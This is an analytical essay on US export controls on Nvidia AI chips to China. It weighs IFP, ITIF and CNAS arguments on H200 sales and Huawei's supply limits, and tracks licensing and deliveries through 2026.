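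In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) argues that how many chips China gets matters far more than which ones. He cites IFP's estimate that China would buy over 2 million H200s in a year without limits, but thinks a couple of hundred thousand would leave the American lead mostly intact. Washington could control the number through licenses, as it did in the Middle East. It announced huge sales there in May 2025, but six months later had approved only 35,000 chips for Saudi and Emirati firms.

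IFP's formula puts the US advantage in computing power at 9.8x before any sales, measured in FP8 and assuming elastic supply and 4 percent smuggling. Selling China 200,000 H200s lowers it to 8.5x, a million to 5.6x and 2 million to 3.9x. Even the drop to 8.5x may be overstated, because Phillips-Robins expects many of the first chips to replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. IFP's numbers are therefore a strong argument against unlimited sales but a fairly weak one against a small quota, provided the administration sticks to it.

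### Would sales hold Huawei back?

The main argument for selling is that a ban helps Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets it out most fully. ITIF argues that Chinese chipmakers gain customers and money when Nvidia can't sell, while Nvidia loses revenue it could spend on research. Sales would also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Switching to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, is slow and expensive, so developers who have switched may not come back.

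Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar case, saying that blocking the B30A could let China pull ahead in AI, according to The Decoder. Months earlier, he had described China as "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025) responded to that remark in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by pointing to major bottlenecks in Chinese hardware.

ITIF's best evidence is that, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been doing what China wanted. But the same evidence also weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent, because an American license can't keep Chinese developers on CUDA if Beijing will turn away Nvidia's chips to protect Huawei.

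ITIF also claims that China doesn't need the H200 because it already has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity. That figure seems to describe data centers in general. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which would give China only about 9 percent of the world's total.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap, however strong demand is. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies in 2025, after adjusting for quality. It assumed that 12.5 percent of Chinese dies were usable, compared with 60 percent of Nvidia's, which widens the gap to 170 to 180 times. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it expected a gap of 70 times in 2026. Huawei would sell everything it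 made whether or not Nvidia sold to China, partly because Beijing reserves some of the market for domestic chips. Nvidia's chips would therefore add to China's supply and replace very little of it.

McGuire reached much the same view separately, estimating that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only 4 or 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. ITIF points to Huawei's supernodes, which link hundreds or thousands of weaker chips into one system, but each supernode uses up chips that Huawei is short of. McGuire calculates that Huawei could build about 600 of the largest supernodes by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

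Events in 2026 mostly support IFP's argument about supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs fell short of demand and that the chip's price rose by about 20 percent. A company that can't meet demand isn't losing many sales to Nvidia. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

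Huawei found a way around part of the memory bottleneck. IFP had calculated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 275,000 Huawei 910Cs in 2026, and Epoch AI later reached a similar figure, 240,000 chips of a newer type. But about half of Huawei's output that year was the 950PR, which probably uses cheaper, slower memory. It has half the 910C's memory bandwidth and suits the stage of inference that reads the user's prompt. Peddie also reports that Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters. IFP had expected no Chinese chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, but one may now do so early that year, at least in its specifications.

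The argument that a ban would improve Huawei's software is harder to dismiss. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could optimize for it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA but could improve quickly through work with Chinese labs. IFP conceded in a footnote that a complete ban might push Huawei's chips toward expert users like DeepSeek, who would improve the software. It answered that this was happening anyway, and that better software is of little use without chips to run it on. That answer is good for the next few years but gets weaker if Chinese chip factories catch up.

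In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, the blogger thezvi answers the point about dependence differently and argues that customers get more attached to AI models than to the chips they run on. Chinese companies could win users with models running on Nvidia chips and later move those models to Huawei chips without users noticing much.

In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026), ITIF still prefers targeted enforcement to sweeping new restrictions, which Castro thinks would benefit Chinese competitors.

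### Controlling the machines instead

IFP agrees with ITIF that Washington should aim to hold Huawei back, but it would do so by targeting Huawei's factories. Its main proposal is to end all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, could still sell most Chinese buyers an older model, the NXT:1980, that is good enough to make 7-nanometer processors and advanced HBM. Chinese toolmakers had no share of the market for such machines. IFP also wants HBM makers to check their customers more carefully, so that memory doesn't reach Huawei through middlemen.

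The second proposal seems well targeted, since Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The first needs the Dutch government's help, and Phillips-Robins argues that selling H200s makes this harder to get. Allies have accepted losses because Washington told them that keeping this technology from China was vital. They may be less willing to accept them once Nvidia is selling there.

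### Trump turns down the Blackwell

While Trump was considering whether to allow B30A sales to China, Fist told Reuters that allowing any meaningful quantity would mean "functionally ending the export control regime" (Freifeld, *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*). Senior officials said that Trump and Xi did not discuss Blackwell chips in the end. On November 2, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that only American customers should have the most advanced Blackwell chips, though he had hinted at the opposite a week earlier, according to Reuters' *Blackwell Chips Won't Be Exported* (2025). On November 4, his press secretary said that selling the Blackwell to China was "not something we're interested in" at this time, The Wire China reports.

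This left some doubt about the B30A, which was not the most advanced Blackwell chip. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) relayed a report that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A either. Nvidia, which had already given samples to several Chinese customers, responded that it had "zero share" of China's data-center computing market and did not include any in its forecasts.

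## What happened after the H200 was approved

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He had refused to allow sales of the Blackwell five weeks earlier, and IFP had published its H200 paper the day before. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the United States would get 25 percent of the money in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), repeats Trump's reasoning that the sales would strengthen national security.

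*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, took effect on January 15. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a license for a chip as fast as the H200. It now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B30A, with a TPP of 30,000, would exceed the first. IFP had asked BIS in April 2025 to take memory bandwidth into account, and the rule does so, but it also lets more chips through.

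The new rule also softens the supercomputer rule on which IFP had based its legal case against the H20. About 3,000 H200s reach 200 petaflop/s in FP32, so almost any large order would have run into it. Chips that meet the new conditions now get case-by-case review there too. The main conditions are:

- Nvidia's total exports of the H200 to China can't exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States since the chip's launch, measured in TPP.
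- The exports must not delay any American order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent American lab must test a sample from every shipment, inside the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military user, must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and must describe how it will guard them.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200 is made in Taiwan and has to enter the United States to be tested, so Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on it. The tariff on a $27,000 chip is $6,750.

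### Who would check the conditions

In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security call the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer can pass chips to someone else in China or let others use them over the internet. The rule relies on companies like Alibaba to screen and report those users, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and the security services.

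*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that BIS has little leverage over a buyer. The H200 can't be disabled remotely, and a company that has just bought several hundred thousand chips may not mind being refused more. The memo also argues that the supply condition is hard to enforce. An American customer whose order is late might complain to BIS, but BIS can't see the foundries' order books, and the foundries have no reason to share them.

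Both critics used to employ one of IFP's chip researchers, so they are not fully independent of it. But other evidence supports their point about BIS's limited means. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. An agency that struggles to process applications is unlikely to keep track of who logs in to a data center in Shenzhen.

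CNAS suggests requiring location checks, as IFP did in April 2025, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed some of the technology. These checks would help detect chips that have been moved, but not chips that are used remotely. The cap on volume is easier to enforce because BIS only needs Nvidia's sales figures and its own license records, but the administration wrote the cap and can change it.

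### Would American buyers go short?

On March 27, 2026, IFP addressed the January rule's supply condition in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*. The rule does not explain how to judge whether an export would leave American customers short. IFP proposed assessing chips already in stock separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

It found only weak public evidence of harm from selling chips already in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 in early 2026. Hardly anyone outside China was buying them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet the price of renting an H200 rose over 2025, from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00, possibly because data centers short of power and space keep using their old Hopper chips but reserve any new capacity for Blackwells.

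IFP applies a strict test to chips in stock, counting a sale as diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to China. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, while American online prices ran from $30,000 to $34,000, and anyone paying those prices would surely have preferred the Chinese one. IFP could therefore have reached a stronger conclusion by its own test. It held back because large American buyers negotiate privately, and some reportedly pay as little as $17,000. The BIS rule is about delayed orders and doesn't mention price. With 950,000 chips in stock, sales to China seem unlikely to have delayed American orders.

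New production is different because it uses scarce parts. Every leading AI chip needs a processor die, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the two. IFP found that all three were sold out. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced production was three times capacity, and the memory maker Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' orders. In March, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia moved factory capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. This is good evidence that the H200 competes with better chips for factory capacity.

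To measure the loss, IFP counted memory stacks. An H200 has six and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip slightly slower than the B300, has eight of the same type. Making 100,000 H200s therefore takes 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. In FP8, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion:

(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7

The B200s that Nvidia could have made instead would have had 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. IFP concludes that the United States loses more computing power from each export than China gains.

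The calculation assumes that the supply of this memory is completely fixed, and IFP calls the results maximum trade-offs. It also assumes that memory is what limits production. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one, so if dies were the limit instead, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s and the ratio would fall to 1.1. IFP usually assumes that 75 percent of displaced chips would have gone to American data centers. On that assumption, the American loss is 1.3 times China's gain if memory is the limit, but 0.85 times if dies are. Producing new H200s very probably did leave American buyers with fewer chips in 2026, but whether they lost more than China gained depends on whether memory or dies ran out first.

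BIS's required certification committed Nvidia to the opposite view. IFP's appendix lists questions BIS could ask to test such a claim. Some are for TSMC and the memory makers, because Nvidia can't know what they would do with the freed capacity.

### Nearly 900,000 licenses, few deliveries

For the first half of 2026, the Chinese and US governments took turns holding up H200 sales. In January, Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. On January 28, Edwards's *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2026) cited a report that Beijing had approved over 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A week later, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that a US security review was now holding up sales, and that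 Chinese customers weren't ordering until they knew the terms. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

The US government kept issuing licenses in the meantime. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release the figures on November 19. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives rounded totals, and J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact ones. By May 11, companies had applied to sell China 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's rival chip. BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, and recorded the licenses as "Approved, not shipped".

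On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, and BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. BIS also approved 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) points out that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The approvals don't necessarily break the January rule, which uses its own definition of a military user, but they suggest that BIS applied that definition narrowly. The committee also reported that Nvidia's applications named several firms the committee considers possible fronts for smuggling.

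By mid-May, Beijing was blocking the chips. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that about ten companies had American licenses but none had received a chip, and that Chinese officials had told them to wait. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

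Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that they had to keep many of the chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

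In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25 and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

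### The chips in Hong Kong and the $2.4 billion

The $2.4 billion in revenue is too small to cover the stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, those chips would cost $16.2 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000.

| | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by May 11 (H200 and MI325X) | 3,444,160 | $93 billion |
| Licensed by May 11 (H200 and MI325X) | 879,868 | $23.8 billion |
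| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25 | about 89,000 (implied) | $2.4 billion |

The sales figure is consistent with the number of chips that reached the mainland. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and nine such buyers would account for nearly all the revenue. If there were only four or five, the sales figure probably includes servers or other equipment.

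It is harder to tell how Nvidia accounted for the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia is unlikely to have booked them as sales in an earlier quarter, since Kessler said in mid-July that very few chips had reached even Hong Kong. Nvidia or its distributors had probably moved the chips there but still owned them, and would count them as sold once Beijing let the customers take them. If the chips traveled by the route the January rule requires, somebody also paid about $4 billion in tariffs on them. That is a lot to pay on chips nobody can use, which is one reason to be cautious about an estimate from two unnamed people.

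These numbers are also relevant to IFP's argument about diverted supply. Nvidia's old stock of 700,000 H200s was almost eight times the 89,000 sold, so the 250,000 it made in early 2026 turned out to be unnecessary. If memory supply was fixed, as IFP assumes, making them meant up to 187,500 fewer B200s for other customers, and China gained almost nothing from the extra H200s.

### How IFP's forecasts turned out

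In March IFP estimated that the cap would allow about 787,500 H200s, and at most a million chips once AMD's were included. CNAS's earlier estimate was higher, at the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, mainly because it assumed that Americans had bought 85 percent of the H200s sold, while IFP assumed 75 percent. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May. Both estimates were close to that total, which suggests that BIS licensed nearly everything its cap allowed. If so, the cap held back far more chips than any judgments about individual buyers did.

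IFP also claimed that a million H200s would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could produce in 2026, which looks too high. IFP's own October estimate of Chinese production is equivalent to about 630,000 H200s, which makes the ratio 1.6. The ratio is four only under the lower of the two Huawei forecasts behind that estimate, and it is 1.1 under Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone.

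IFP was right about demand from Chinese companies, which had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January. Applications to BIS well exceeded that number. Demand was still strong in the fall. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) found a Chinese university paying 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) per H200 in October, more than double what Nvidia reportedly charged. By late October, the quoted price of an eight-chip server had about tripled in a year.

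IFP wrongly expected Beijing's restrictions on American chips to be short-lived, and they lasted through November. Beijing relented twice, with the approvals in January and the deliveries in August, but both times it let in far fewer chips than companies wanted. It had treated the H20 similarly. CNAS understood Beijing better in January, when it described the vague, unpublished restrictions as useful to the Chinese government. The restrictions gave Beijing leverage before a summit with Trump, kept customers coming to Huawei and left Beijing free to change its mind.

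As a result, IFP's main forecast, that large sales would erase most of the American lead in computing power, remains untested. China bought about 89,000 chips, and the licenses would have allowed about ten times as many. Those chips have about a tenth of the processing performance of Huawei's 2026 production, and are fewer than half of the roughly 200,000 that Phillips-Robins had thought harmless. Beijing's decision kept the number down, and Beijing can reverse it, although Nvidia would now have to resume shipping as well.

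### Remote use and the bills in Congress

Chinese labs can use chips without importing them. The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, but a lab can also rent chips that a foreign company owns. Renting abroad matters more while Beijing is holding back imports, because it needs no approval from Chinese customs. In November 2026 the US government introduced a separate rule on chips that Chinese firms use remotely.

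Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, failed in late 2025. IFP took its idea of comparing prices from that bill and wrote its March paper partly to inform the next one, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, despite opposition within the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would let Congress review sales of AI chips to China as it reviews arms sales, and would ban Blackwell sales there for at least two years, as The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026) explains. The ban would put Trump's November 2025 refusal to allow Blackwell sales into law, so he could no longer give it up in talks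 with Xi.

In April, the committee approved more export control bills, again with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment on chip exports that Mast drafted in June. It would exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers.
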